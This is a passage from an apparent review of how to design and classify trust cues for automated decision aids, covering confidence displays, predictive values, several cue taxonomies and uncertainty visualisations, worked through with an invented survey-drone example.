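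The finding about reversals helps explain how the display works. Suppose a pilot follows the aid's diagnosis of wing ice and the aircraft keeps losing speed. A drop in the aid's confidence gives the pilot a reason to doubt this particular diagnosis while there is still time to change the response. An overall reliability of, say, 70% gives no such reason, because it applied equally to the last approach.

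The experiment had no group without an aid, so it shows that displaying current confidence is better than displaying an overall figure, but not that either is better than flying unaided. It also does not separate the effect of the current confidence level from that of the trend, so pilots may have reacted to a fall in confidence rather than to the level itself.

Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, tested confidence displays in a simpler task. Forty-one students viewed simulated radar images for one second each and said whether there was a target. The aid then showed 75%, 50% or 25% confidence that a target was present, except on some trials that had no aid. These figures were accurate, because targets were present in 75%, 50% and 25% of the corresponding images.

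The students' answers followed the display closely. With clear images, they reported a target on about 77%, 52% and 34% of trials. But they also reported more targets that weren't there when the aid was more confident. Their false-alarm rate was 26% when the aid's confidence was 25% and 63% when it was 75%, compared with 36% without the aid. Spain and Bliss describe this as a drawback of displaying confidence and compare it to automation bias, the habit of using an aid's output as a substitute for thinking.

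That reading is open to doubt. Anyone who responds sensibly to a higher chance of a target will report more targets, and some of the extra reports will be wrong. Calculated from the published averages, the students' accuracy on the clear images was about 70% at both 75% and 25% confidence. They would have been right 75% of the time at each level if they had always answered "target" at 75% and "no target" at 25%. So they seem to have given the confidence display too little weight, even though their false alarms rose.

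The experiment gives better evidence about labels that describe the aid's quality. Spain and Bliss told half the students that the aid was highly advanced and the other half that it was obsolete, although both groups saw the same confidence levels, and each level corresponded to the same share of targets. With poor images and 50% confidence, students told the aid was advanced had a false-alarm rate of 68%, compared with 58% for those told it was obsolete. The label changed decisions but contained no information about any image, which is why an item has to improve decisions.

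### Which probability to show

A designer who decides to show a probability can choose from several. For example, an alarm might warn of a danger that is present in 10% of cases (the base rate). It might sound in 90% of dangerous cases (the hit rate) and in 10% of harmless ones (the false-alarm rate).

Out of 1,000 cases, 100 are dangerous and 900 are harmless. The alarm sounds in 90 of the dangerous cases and 90 of the harmless ones, so half of its alarms are correct. It stays silent in the other 10 dangerous cases and 810 harmless ones, so silence is correct in 810 of 820 cases, or about 99%.

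These two figures, 50% and 99%, are the alarm's predictive values, and they are what an operator needs. Someone who has just heard the alarm wants to know how likely it is that there is danger. The hit rate gives the chance of an alarm when there is danger, which is not the same thing. To get from one to the other, the operator would have to know the base rate and apply Bayes' rule. With hit rate *H*, false-alarm rate *F* and base rate *b*, the chance of danger after an alarm is

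*Hb* / (*Hb* + *F*(1 − *b*)).

Few people could do this while monitoring anything else. A person who sees "hit rate 90%" will probably take it to mean that nine alarms in ten are real.

Du, Huang and Yang (2020) tested which figures about a detector's reliability help people use it. In a simulated surveillance task, 60 participants did a tracking task while looking for threats with the help of an imperfect detector. They learned either the detector's overall likelihood of being right, its predictive values, or its hit rate and correct rejection rate (the share of harmless cases in which it stays silent). Those who knew the predictive values or the overall likelihood relied on the detector more appropriately and scored higher than those who knew the hit and correct rejection rates.

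It may seem surprising that the overall likelihood helped, because in the example above it is 90%, which is far too high for an alarm that is right half the time. How misleading it is depends on the base rate:

| Base rate of danger | Alarm is right | Silence is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 99% |
| 30% | 79% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |

The alarm's hit rate, false-alarm rate and overall accuracy (90%) are the same in every row. Overall accuracy equals both predictive values when danger is present half the time, so showing it does not mislead operators. But in most safety work danger is rare, and overall accuracy then makes alarms look much more trustworthy than they are. The finding on overall likelihood is therefore a weak reason to display that figure for a rare danger.

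The table also shows that predictive values become wrong if the alarm moves to a setting with a different base rate, so whoever maintains the display has to update the base rate. A manufacturer who tested this alarm on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless cases could truthfully print 90% on it, but a buyer who used it where 1% of cases are dangerous would find that 11 alarms in 12 were false.

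Separate figures for alarms and silence are useful because operators respond to the two separately. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) follows the psychologist Meyer in calling the response to an alarm "compliance" and the response to silence "reliance", a narrower sense of the word than usual. These responses are partly independent, and different factors affect them. After many false alarms, an operator may learn to ignore the alarm but still find its silence just as reassuring.

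How an operator should act on a predictive value depends on the stakes. After an alarm that is right half the time, acting is worthwhile if missing a danger would do more harm than acting needlessly. After silence, the odds against danger are 81 to 1, so acting is worthwhile only if missing a danger would do more than 81 times as much harm as acting needlessly. Some precautions take so little effort that they meet this condition. Comparing two position receivers, for example, takes a ship's officer a minute or so, which is a very small loss compared with running aground.

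### Choosing the fewest outputs

Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues (2020), in *Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems*, treat the choice of what to display as an optimization problem. The user sets a goal for a machine, such as a course to follow, and the automation handles the detailed control. The designer starts with a list of quantities the display could show and looks for the smallest set that satisfies two constraints. The display must let the user follow what matters for the task (the situation awareness constraint), and it must provide enough information for the user's level of trust.

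Their example is a robot that moves along a line and carries a camera that can turn. The user has to keep the robot above a minimum speed. The display can show position, velocity, acceleration and camera heading, in any combination, which gives 15 possible displays.

Vinod and colleagues score each display by how many independent quantities the user can work out from it. They assume that a user who can see a quantity can also tell how fast it is changing. A user who watches the position can therefore work out the velocity and acceleration, but working out the velocity from the acceleration also requires knowing the starting speed.

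| Display shows | User can work out | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Position, velocity, acceleration | 3 |
| Velocity | Velocity, acceleration | 2 |
| Acceleration | Acceleration | 1 |
| Camera heading | Camera heading | 1 |
| Position and camera heading | All four | 4 |

If *S* is the set of displayed quantities, *T* the set that defines the task, and Γ the score, the problem is to make *S* as small as possible subject to

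Γ(*S*) = Γ(*S* ∪ *T*) and Γ(*S*) ≥ *m*.

The first condition means that adding the task quantities to the display would give the user nothing new. It rules out three of the 15 displays: acceleration alone, camera heading alone, and the two together. In the second condition, *m* is a minimum score that rises as the user's trust falls. Vinod and colleagues suggest setting it from a trust questionnaire or by measuring the user's behaviour. When *m* is 1 or 2, for a trusting user, either the velocity or the position is enough. When *m* is 3, only the position is enough on its own. When *m* is 4, the smallest display shows both position and heading.

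Checking every combination is impractical with many quantities, since just 20 allow more than a million displays. However, adding a quantity never raises the score of a large display more than it would raise the score of a smaller display contained in it. For demanding trust levels, the designer can therefore build a display step by step, each time adding the quantity that raises the score most. Vinod and colleagues prove a limit on how much larger than necessary the resulting display can be, and they demonstrate the method on a standard power grid model with 118 nodes.

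This states the trade-off between too little and too much information precisely, but its assumptions limit its use for trust cues. A display that gives less information isn't always easier to use. For example, position counts for more than velocity in this scheme, but someone who has to keep a robot above a minimum speed would surely rather see the speed than estimate it from changes in position.

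The method also assumes that the automation works correctly. The displayed quantities all describe the machine under control, not how well the automation is working. Vinod and colleagues concentrate on low trust, where more information might reassure the user, and leave overtrust for possible extensions. The rule would have the wrong effect for an operator who trusts too much, because it permits the sparsest display when trust is high. It would have permitted a sparser display for the officers of the Royal Majesty, who trusted their navigation system almost completely and needed more evidence about it.

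### When the displayed confidence is wrong

System confidence is an output of the aid, and it can be wrong for the same reasons as the aid's other outputs. An aid that misidentifies something else as ice may still display very high confidence. If operators follow the displayed confidence, they will repeat its errors.

In the icing project, Bragg and colleagues' neural network estimated the severity of icing almost perfectly in simulation. But most of that accuracy came from a model of the forces on the aircraft's control surfaces, and they warned that such accuracy might not be available in practice. They also found that long atmospheric waves, 8 to 24 kilometres from crest to crest, can reduce an aircraft's performance in a way that resembles icing. A network trained without examples of these waves might report ice with high confidence when the aircraft flew through them. Its test results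 would not reveal the problem, because the test data would not contain the waves either. The same doubt applies to a language model's stated confidence in an answer.

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) describes an experiment in which people shared control of a simulated robot that gave either no assessment of its own ability, a random one, or an informed one. The task failed significantly less often with informed assessments than with none. Participants' use of automatic and manual control followed the robot's assessments. That is desirable when the assessments are informed, but people can also act on a worthless assessment if nothing marks it as worthless.

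Taylor's dogfight display showed the estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, which proved difficult to compute. Taylor concluded that the estimate had to be reliable to be useful. It came from an assessor separate from the software that flew the aircraft, but Taylor thought it would probably be best to combine such an assessor's estimate with the software's own. The flying software revised its assessments several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display enough for a person to follow.

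An error in displayed confidence can be harmless if it doesn't change the operator's decision. In the drone example, judging a route alone takes five minutes and a wrong decision wastes an hour, so the operator should ignore the aid when its chance of being right is below about 67% (the operator's own 75%, minus 5/60 for the time spent judging). In fog, the aid's true chance of being right is 55%. If the display shows 65%, the operator still judges the route alone, which is the right choice. If it shows 70%, the operator accepts the aid's classification, so the cue provides no benefit and the operator loses an average of 7 minutes per foggy route compared with judging alone.

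Errors that understate the aid's accuracy have to be larger than those that overstate it before they affect the operator's decision, but they then waste more time. The aid is right on 95% of clear routes, so the display would have to understate its accuracy by more than 28 points before the operator stopped using the aid. If that happened on all 75 clear routes in every 100, the operator would lose 17 minutes on each, or more than 21 hours in total. A designer who knows the operator's threshold can concentrate on testing the displayed confidence near it.

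The designer can test the displayed confidence by grouping past classifications by confidence level and counting how many in each group were right. If the aid showed 80% on 50 foggy routes and was right on 28, its confidence in fog is far too high, even though with 50 routes the measured accuracy of 56% has a margin of about 14 points either way. The designer also needs to know the right answers, which is often impossible for routes the operator rejected, because nobody learns whether the drone would have crashed. Flying some rejected routes in simulation, or with a cheap drone, would supply some of the missing answers.

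An aid's confidence estimates can become inaccurate when conditions change, even if they were well tested. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that people need to readjust their reliance when a system's performance fluctuates or when it conflicts with other sources. Operators can do this only if they can see one of those other sources, so the display should include at least one item that does not come from the aid's assessment of itself.

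### Choosing items for the survey drone display

The drone operator's display has room for three of the eleven items. The most valuable is the aid's record in the present weather, such as "right on 11 of the last 20 foggy routes". It helps the operator tell which routes to decide alone and which ones the aid handles better. The record is based on outcomes rather than the aid's estimate of its own accuracy, and the number 20 shows the operator how small the sample is. The aid's confidence in each classification could eventually replace this record, because foggy routes may differ in difficulty, but only after the designer has checked that confidence against enough flights in fog.

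The display also shows the hazard closest to the route, with its distance. This is the kind of status information that did less harm when wrong in Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, since the operator can compare it with the map. The last item is the age of the weather forecast. If the forecast feed stops, the aid may keep classifying routes from old data, much as the Royal Majesty's receiver kept supplying positions without satellite signals. The aid's record and confidence could both still look normal.

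The display should not show the aid's overall accuracy or its hit and false-alarm rates. The operator would have to combine those two rates with a base rate to learn anything about the route in question.

The results of the last ten flights reflect the weather the drones have just flown in, so they can mislead operators when the weather changes. After ten clear routes, there is a 60% chance that the display would show a perfect score, and it would still show that score when fog came in and the aid's accuracy fell to 55%. These results are a more tempting item to display because they change constantly and are easy to understand.

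The three chosen items take five seconds each to read, or 25 minutes per 100 routes. This reduces the most time a perfect cue could save from 175 minutes to 150.

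## How are trust cues classified?

A taxonomy of trust cues groups them by the kind of evidence they give, so a designer can check which kinds a display lacks. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, a survey of research on one person supervising one automated agent, offers a taxonomy for this purpose. It classifies what the person needs to know, beyond the agent's recommendation, to decide whether to accept it.

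Lee and See's categories of purpose, process and performance form a small taxonomy. Of the eleven candidate items for the survey drone display, two concerned purpose, four process and five performance. The three chosen items cover process (the nearest hazard and the age of the forecast) and performance (the record in the present weather), but not purpose.

That gap could matter. One of the rejected purpose items was the types of drone the aid was designed for, which the operator can ignore while the fleet stays the same. If the company bought drones that were twice as heavy and handled gusts less well, the hazard distance and forecast age would still look normal, and the record in fog would describe flights by the old drones. The operator would need a mark beside each route assigned to a drone the aid was not designed for. A designer might think of adding this mark without a taxonomy, but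 an empty category makes it harder to overlook.

### The taxonomy of de Visser and colleagues

*A design methodology for trust cue calibration in cognitive agents* (De Visser, Cohen and colleagues, 2014) presents a taxonomy that lists "all possible information that can influence a trust judgment". The taxonomy helps designers choose trust cues, which are visualizations that show the risk and uncertainty of the information they accompany. The cues are meant to bring an operator's view of a system's trustworthiness into line with its actual trustworthiness, as more advanced algorithms make it harder for operators to check and understand how decision aids reach their decisions.

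The paper applies the method to a scenario in which advanced automation manages missions for several unmanned vehicles. It presents specific cues for this planner at five levels of trust evidence, meant to support the operator through every phase of a mission. The abstract does not name the levels or describe the individual cues, and there is no reason to assume that the levels match those in any other scheme.

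Risk and uncertainty differ, and an operator may need to see both. Suppose the survey drone aid is 70% confident in its classification of each of two routes, one over a field and one over a reservoir. A wrong decision about the field route wastes an hour on average, while one about the reservoir route wastes five hours because nobody can recover a drone from the water. As before, the operator is right 75% of the time and takes five minutes to judge a route.

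| Route | Cost of a wrong decision | Operator should judge alone if the aid's chance of being right is below | Best choice at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 60 minutes | 67% | Accept the aid's classification |
| Reservoir | 300 minutes | 73% | Judge the route alone |

Both routes have the same uncertainty, but their risks differ, which changes the right decision. If the display showed only the 70%, the operator would have to remember what lay under each route.

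A designer who works from a full list of influences on trust still has to check each one for relevance, in Schlicker and colleagues' sense. Okamura (2020), in *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation*, cites two reviews that found 29 and 31 factors in the development of trust, with many interactions among them. The factors he describes include the operator's age, culture and workload, which are not evidence about the aid.

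### Trust as an argument

This taxonomy draws partly on a model of trust in decision aids that Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman published in 1998. Marvin Cohen and Raja Parasuraman also co-wrote the 2014 paper. In the earlier model, trust is specific to a situation and rests on arguments about the aid. An operator may have reasons to expect a good result from the aid in some circumstances but not in others.

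The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's standard account of the parts of an argument (1958) makes it easier to see what each cue contributes. Here it is applied to one classification by the survey drone aid:

| Part | What it does | Drone example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States the conclusion | The aid is right that this route is unsafe |
| Grounds | Give the facts behind it | A mast stands 30 metres from the route |
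| Warrant | Links the facts to the conclusion | When the aid finds a hazard this close, it is usually right |
| Backing | Supports the link | The aid was right on 11 of the last 20 foggy routes |
| Qualifier | Gives the strength of the conclusion | The aid is 70% confident |
| Rebuttal | Names a condition that would defeat it | The forecast is out of date |

This shows how cues relate to each other, which a list of categories would not. A record of 11 out of 20 is poor backing for the word "usually" and doesn't justify a confidence of 70%, so an operator who sees both figures has a reason to doubt the higher one. If the forecast is ten hours old, even an excellent record doesn't support the classification, because that record comes from fresh data.

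The same analysis applies to the Royal Majesty. The officers' hourly plots supported the map only on the assumption that the two were independent, which was false. That assumption would have been easier to question if someone had written the argument out.

An operator can't work through a six-part argument for every route, though, and the list of possible rebuttals has no natural end. The six-part structure is probably more useful to the designer, who can display the parts that vary from route to route and show a rebuttal only when it applies.

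### Transparency levels

Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published the situation awareness-based agent transparency model in 2014. Transparency, in a definition that Okamura quotes, is how well an interface helps an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. The model divides this information into three levels, which follow the psychologist Mica Endsley's division of situation awareness into perceiving, understanding and predicting:

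- **Level 1, status.** What the agent is doing now and what it is trying to achieve.
- **Level 2, reasoning.** Why it is doing this, including the conditions and constraints it has taken into account.
- **Level 3, projection.** What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is.

On the drone display, "Route 14: unsafe" would be level 1, and the mast 30 metres away would be level 2. Level 3 might add the aid's prediction, with 70% confidence, that gusts will push the drone to within ten metres of the mast.

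The levels help identify displays that give results without reasons. The Royal Majesty's console showed where the ship supposedly was (level 1) and the track ahead of it (roughly level 3). It did not show how the system had arrived at the position, which is level 2 information and would have revealed the fault. The levels also make it simple to build displays for comparison by adding one level at a time, as several experiments with operators of unmanned vehicles have done.

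But a display can cover all three levels and still mislead. In fog, the drone aid could state its classification, explain it and predict what would happen, yet be wrong 45% of the time. The operator would see a coherent account of the aid's view of the route, but not how often such accounts are true. The definition of transparency includes performance, so a designer can include past results, but the words "status, reasoning, projection" do little to prompt this. Okamura also notes that transparency done poorly can create more uncertainty about an agent.

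### Algorithmic assurances

A broader scheme comes from research on autonomous vehicles. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, defines an assurance as any property or behaviour of an artificially intelligent agent that raises or lowers a user's trust. He later revised the survey with Nisar Ahmed under the title *Dave…I can assure you …that it's going to be all right …* (2017). In engineering, "assurance" also has an older, narrower meaning, which is structured evidence that a system meets its specification.

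Israelsen mainly argues that researchers in separate fields have been working on the same problem. Some try to make models interpretable or explainable, and others verify or certify them. In his view, they all ultimately want users to trust a system to operate in a certain way and to behave appropriately towards it. He also found that Corritore and colleagues had earlier used the term "trust cues" in research on online shopping to mean the properties of websites that affect customers' trust in a vendor.

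His example is an unmanned ground vehicle that has to leave a road network without being caught by a pursuer. Sensors along the roads detect the pursuer only occasionally. A human operator, who doesn't know in detail how the vehicle makes decisions, can question it, give it information, or switch it between an aggressive and a conservative stance. The vehicle might give an assurance by stating its chance of escaping under the current plan, or by reporting that the mission is not going as expected. The assurance affects the operator's trust, and the operator then approves, rejects or changes the plan. The vehicle acts on that response, and the cycle repeats.

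Israelsen insists that an assurance can affect the operator's behaviour only through trust. This separates cues from controls. A warning on the drone display that the aid does badly in fog is an assurance. Disabling the "accept" button in fog may be safer in some cases, but it is a control, because it forces the operator to judge the route whatever they believe about the aid.

For classification, the most useful part of the survey is its list of the agent capabilities that Israelsen treats as sources of assurances: reasoning, knowledge representation, planning, learning, perception, movement, and interaction with other agents. A designer can use the list to check what evidence the operator has about each capability. For the ground vehicle, evidence about perception could be the time since a sensor last detected the pursuer, and evidence about planning could be the estimated chance of escape.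 Israelsen concedes that the boundaries are unclear, for instance between planning and reasoning.

He defines assurances by their effect, so they include features that raise trust for no good reason. That definition is sensible in a survey of everything that affects trust, but a designer also needs a way to separate good assurances from bad ones.

### Warranted and expensive cues

Liao and Sundar (2022) make that separation central to *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*. They are concerned that well-meaning designers may choose cues that people misread, and that dishonest designers may use cues to win trust that their systems do not deserve.

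Their model, MATCH, describes how a cue gets from the system to the user. An AI model's trustworthiness depends on its ability, the benevolence of the intentions behind it, and the integrity of its process, which correspond to performance, purpose and process. Users encounter cues about these attributes through the content the AI generates, transparency features such as explanations, and interaction. On the drone display, the classification is content and the nearest hazard is a transparency feature. Interaction would let the operator move the route away from the mast and see whether the classification changed. The other schemes don't single out interaction cues, though the what-if tool in Macbeth and colleagues' system would provide them.

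Users may examine a cue carefully or apply a heuristic, a rule of thumb such as "if other people recommend it, it must be good". They are more likely to use heuristics when they lack the time, ability or motivation to look closely. Liao and Sundar draw here on research about websites. In a survey of 2,500 people, Fogg (2003) found 18 types of cue that people often noticed when judging whether to trust a site. They mentioned the site's look most often.

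A designer can't assume that accurate information will produce accurate trust. In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar propose a checklist for what they call a warranted cue. One requirement is calibration, which means that people's judgement based on the cue must match the attribute it reflects. They suggest testing this by changing the quality of the attribute and measuring whether trust changes with it.

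For the drone aid, the designer could prepare two versions, one that is right on 55% of foggy routes and one that is right on 85%. The display would show "right on 11 of the last 20" for the first and "right on 17 of the last 20" for the second. The cue would pass if the accuracy operators expected rose from about 55% to 85%. A rise from 68% to 72% would mean that operators noticed the record but gave it far too little weight. A polished screen design would fail because it looks the same for both versions.

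An expensive cue is one that the system's creator must spend resources to provide. Liao and Sundar recommend expensive cues as an industry practice because they make deception harder. Economists reason similarly about costly signals, and an invented example shows when this reasoning holds. Suppose buyers' trust is worth $100,000 to a manufacturer and an independent audit costs $30,000. A good aid passes the audit 90% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time.

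| | Expected value of passing | Cost | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of a good aid | $90,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Maker of a bad aid | $20,000 | $30,000 | −$10,000 |

Only the maker of the good aid has a reason to pay for the audit, so the certificate is evidence of quality. If trust were worth $200,000, the maker of the bad aid could also expect a net gain of $10,000, and more bad aids would carry certificates. The audit helps distinguish good aids from bad ones because a bad aid is less likely to pass. A cost that is the same for every maker and buys a guaranteed result, such as the price of an advertising campaign, reveals little about quality.

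*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* also distinguishes extrinsic cues, which come from processes outside the model's development, such as user reviews, audit trails and evidence of regulatory oversight. These cues can support trust in a model, but once the aid is in use, a certificate has the same weakness as an overall reliability figure.

Liao and Sundar, like Israelsen, define a cue broadly. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) follows Liao and Sundar in counting as a cue any information that can contribute to a person's trust assessment, including performance metrics, explanations and model documentation. Only some of these cues will be warranted.

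### Four drone cues under four schemes

To show how the schemes differ, the table applies each one to the same four cues from the invented example. The cues are the three items from the drone display and the aid's confidence in its current classification. Some of the entries are debatable.

| Cue | Part of an argument | Transparency level | Capability behind the assurance | Attribute in MATCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
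| Right on 11 of the last 20 foggy routes | Backing | 1 as a report of performance, 3 as a guide to likely error | The aid as a whole | Ability |
| Mast 30 metres from the route | Grounds | 2 | Reasoning | Process integrity |
| Forecast ten hours old | Rebuttal | 1 | Perception, if the forecast feed is part of the aid | Process integrity, if the feed is part of the AI |
| Aid 70% confident | Qualifier | 3 | Reasoning | Ability |

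The age of the forecast is the hardest cue to classify. Israelsen's assurances are properties of the agent, and Liao and Sundar limit MATCH to trust in the AI model or models underlying a system. A designer who draws the boundary around the route-classification software could reasonably conclude that the weather feed is someone else's responsibility. Similarly, someone using a checklist for only the receiver or only the autopilot on the Royal Majesty might have found nothing missing. The argument-based model includes the forecast wherever the boundary is drawn, because an old forecast defeats the conclusion.

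The schemes also differ on whether the aid's record and its confidence are the same kind of evidence. In MATCH both concern ability, and both can count as level 3 transparency. This could lead a designer short of space to substitute one for the other, even though the two can support opposite decisions, as a confidence of 70% and a record of 55% do on a foggy route over a field. The argument-based model separates them, since the record is evidence for the aid's reliability and the confidence is a statement that needs such evidence.

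Displayed confidence and a track record also differ in how hard they are to fake. A manufacturer can easily make an aid display high confidence, but if the survey company compiles the track record from its own flight results, the manufacturer can improve it only by improving the aid. This difference matters less when the company builds its own aid and has no reason to deceive its operators.

A safety certificate would fit some classification schemes but not others. In Liao and Sundar's scheme, it is an extrinsic cue, and Israelsen counts certification as a way to give assurance. It does not clearly fit any of the transparency levels, which describe the agent's actions and reasoning.

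None of the schemes has a category for evidence about the operator, such as how often the operator does better than the aid in fog. A trainee who does even worse than the drone aid in fog should rely on it there, but could not tell this from information about the aid alone. De Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023) later argued for trust calibration that adapts in real time and runs in both directions, so that the machine also adjusts its trust in the person.

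For this display, the argument-based model is the best guide to how the cues bear on the decision, and the test for warranted cues is the best way to check whether operators understand the cues. The transparency levels are quicker to apply and would suit a first review of a design.

### Do the schemes lead to better displays?

A useful classification should help designers make displays that operators use better than displays designed without it. The evidence that existing classifications do this is weak. De Visser and colleagues' abstract describes an application to a scenario but no comparison with other designs. Liao and Sundar illustrate MATCH with a hypothetical system. Israelsen acknowledges that much of the research he surveys deals with trust only informally, so it is unclear how effective the resulting assurances would be in practice.

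Researchers have done the most experimental work on the transparency model, but their experiments compare displays that contain different levels of information. These comparisons can show that operators benefit from seeing an agent's reasoning. Because the researchers chose the contents of every display, the experiments can't show whether knowing the three levels helps designers make better displays.

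*PADTHAI-MM* (2024) comes closer because it concerns the design process. It notes that guidelines drawn from intelligence analysts' working practice often lack an explicit connection to research on trust. It then develops and validates an iterative framework that matches design options to the information users need to trust a system. But a validation can show an advantage over unaided design only if it includes designers who work without the framework.

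A direct test would give two groups of designers the same aid and the same description of the operator's task, but give only one group the taxonomy. Each operator would use one of the resulting displays, and the researchers would compare the operators' decisions between the two groups. The test would be difficult to run because it needs many designers. Suppose operators' accuracy varies between designers' displays with a standard deviation of three percentage points, and the taxonomy improves accuracy by two points on average. The researchers would need about 36 designers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level. With five operators per display, they would also need 360 operators.

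An easier test would be to give designers a display with known omissions, such as the missing mark for heavier drones, and count how many they find with and without the taxonomy. This would measure whether the taxonomy does its job of helping designers find omissions, but not whether it improves operators' decisions. A taxonomy could even score well on this test while making displays worse, if designers fill every empty category with an item that takes time to read but never changes a decision.

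## How should a trust cue be drawn?

The form of a cue may affect whether operators read it correctly. The table lists six ways to tell the survey drone operator that the aid does poorly in fog.

| Form | On the drone display | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "55%" beside the classification | The chance that the route is safe |
| Word | "Low reliability" | 40% to one operator, 70% to another |
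| Colour | An amber border | A hazard on the route |
| Icon | A small cloud | A weather report |
| Trend line | The aid's monthly record in fog | A chance rise in a small sample looks like real improvement |
| Change in the route's own symbol | A dashed line on the map | A provisional route |

Several of these misreadings occur because nearly everything else on the display describes the route. The operator will probably take a new mark as another fact about the route, even though it describes the aid.

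People can also see a trust cue where the designer intended none. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, adapted a phone app that predicts when buses will arrive. The app labelled each bus with how late it was running. In pilot tests, some participants treated this label as a sign of how uncertain the prediction was. The label carried no information about uncertainty, so the researchers removed it.

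A percentage is the most exact of the six forms, but many people find probabilities hard to interpret. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* describes mixed results from displaying an aid's confidence. It cites Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), who found that a confidence percentage had little effect on reliance when users also saw the model's accuracy on test data. Words require no arithmetic, but people disagree about what "likely" means. Operators can see colour quickly, but the display may already use it for something else. On Macbeth and colleagues' map, blue, red and yellow stand for safe, unsafe and undetermined routes, so a designer who wanted to show that a "safe" rating was doubtful would need something other than a fourth colour.

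### Blurred icons

A display can also show an aid's uncertainty by changing the symbol itself. In *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, Finger and Bisantz (2002) tested this on a simulated radar screen, where an aid estimated the probability that each contact was hostile or friendly. They degraded or blended the icons to show how uncertain each identification was.

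Their first study checked whether people could understand such icons at all. Participants sorted, ordered and ranked icons from five sets, and they could put them in order of uncertainty. The researchers took three of the sets into a second experiment, in which participants had to identify contacts as hostile or friendly using one of three displays:

- degraded icons with the probabilities in numbers
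- ordinary icons with the probabilities in numbers
- degraded icons alone

Participants who saw only the degraded icons did better than the others on some measures and equally well on the rest, so the numbers gave no advantage even though they were more exact. This may be because a number takes time to read and match to its contact, whereas a blurred icon is already at the contact's location.

The result applies to icons that people had already shown they could rank. Ranking is also easier than reading a value. An operator can see that one icon is blurrier than another without knowing whether the blur means 60% or 75%, and the drone operator's decision changes between those values, at 67%. Blur would therefore be better suited to picking the most doubtful of several contacts than to a task with a fixed threshold.

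Blur has the advantage of looking like uncertainty. *Where Are You?* describes work by MacEachren and colleagues (2012), who asked people how well different map symbols represented uncertainty. Participants found fuzziness and graded point size the most intuitive. This approach assumes that symbols people associate with uncertainty will also help them reason about it, which needs a separate test.

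### Beside the recommendation or merged with it

*When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes extrinsic and intrinsic drawings of uncertainty. An extrinsic drawing adds a separate mark, such as an error bar on a bar chart. An intrinsic drawing uses the same mark to show both the estimate and its uncertainty. For example, the peak of a probability curve shows the most likely arrival time, and its width shows how much earlier or later the bus might arrive.

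Kay and colleagues prefer intrinsic drawings because people tend to give too little weight to information about uncertainty, and a separate mark makes that information easier to treat as peripheral. This is an inference from earlier research, but the Royal Majesty fits it well. The letters SOL and DR, which the officers overlooked, were extrinsic marks beside the coordinates. An intrinsic version would have drawn the ship on the map as a circle that grew while the receiver had no satellites, so an officer could not have read the position without seeing the circle.

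Merging can cause new errors, though. Hurricane maps often show a cone that widens along the forecast path because the storm's position becomes less certain, but many people think it means the storm will grow. An officer might similarly have mistaken a growing circle for the radar's range.

The position of a trust cue is especially important in combat identification, for which Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) studied displays of an aid's reliability. In one type of system, a device on a soldier's rifle sends a signal that a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers. Someone who doesn't answer may be an enemy, or a friend whose transponder has failed. Suppose that one friend in ten fails to answer and no enemy ever does. If half the people a soldier aims at are friends, about 9% of those who don't answer are friends. If 80% are friends, the figure is 29%. A plain red light for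 "no answer" would look the same in both situations. A percentage on a separate screen would distinguish them, but the soldier would have to look away from the target to read it. Showing the reliability in the light itself, for instance by filling only part of it, lets the soldier see both together but is less precise than a percentage.

### Dots that people can count

Kay and colleagues also introduced the quantile dot plot, which shows a probability distribution as a small number of countable outcomes. To draw one with 20 dots, the designer divides the distribution into 20 parts of equal probability and places a dot at the middle of each. Dots pile up where the outcome is most likely. If three of the dots fall before 8:05, the bus has a 15% chance of coming before then.

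The design draws on evidence that people reason better about counts than about percentages. It also lets users choose their own level of risk. Someone who can miss a bus one time in 20 can plan to reach the stop after only one dot, while someone with a more important meeting can plan to arrive before all the dots. An interval or a sentence such as "80% chance of arriving after 8:06" suits only one level of risk.

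In Kay and colleagues' experiment, a plot with few dots reduced the variance of people's probability estimates by a factor of about 1.15 compared with a probability curve, making the estimates only one to three percentage points more precise. Fernandes and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a large online experiment that tested decisions. Participants used one of ten forms of display to choose when to catch a bus. The software then drew the arrival time at random from the predicted distribution, and participants earned money according to the outcome.

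With 50-dot plots, participants' choices had expected payoffs of 97% of the best possible, about five percentage points more than with no information about uncertainty (95% interval: two to eight points). Their decisions were also more consistent. Results with text depended on which probability the sentence gave. Participants decided nearly as well with cumulative plots, whose height at each time shows the chance that the bus has come by then, although earlier studies had suggested that the public finds these plots difficult. Decisions with cumulative plots were better than with the probability curves and intervals that designers often think are simpler.

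Two features of the experiment may not carry over to decision aids. The arrival times came from the same distributions that the displays showed, so the displayed uncertainty was always correct. Participants also learned the outcome of every choice, and decisions with the best displays improved by about five points during the study. A drone operator who cancels a flight doesn't find out how it would have gone.

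On the drone display, 20 dots could show how close the drone is likely to come to the mast. Suppose the aid classifies a route as safe if the drone will stay at least 10 metres away, and six dots fall inside that limit. If the mast is the only hazard, the classification has a 70% chance of being right. The operator should accept it over the field, where the threshold was 67%, but not over the reservoir, where it was 73%. With five dots inside the limit, the operator should accept the classification for both routes, and with seven, for neither. The operator can use the same drawing for both routes and apply a different threshold to each.

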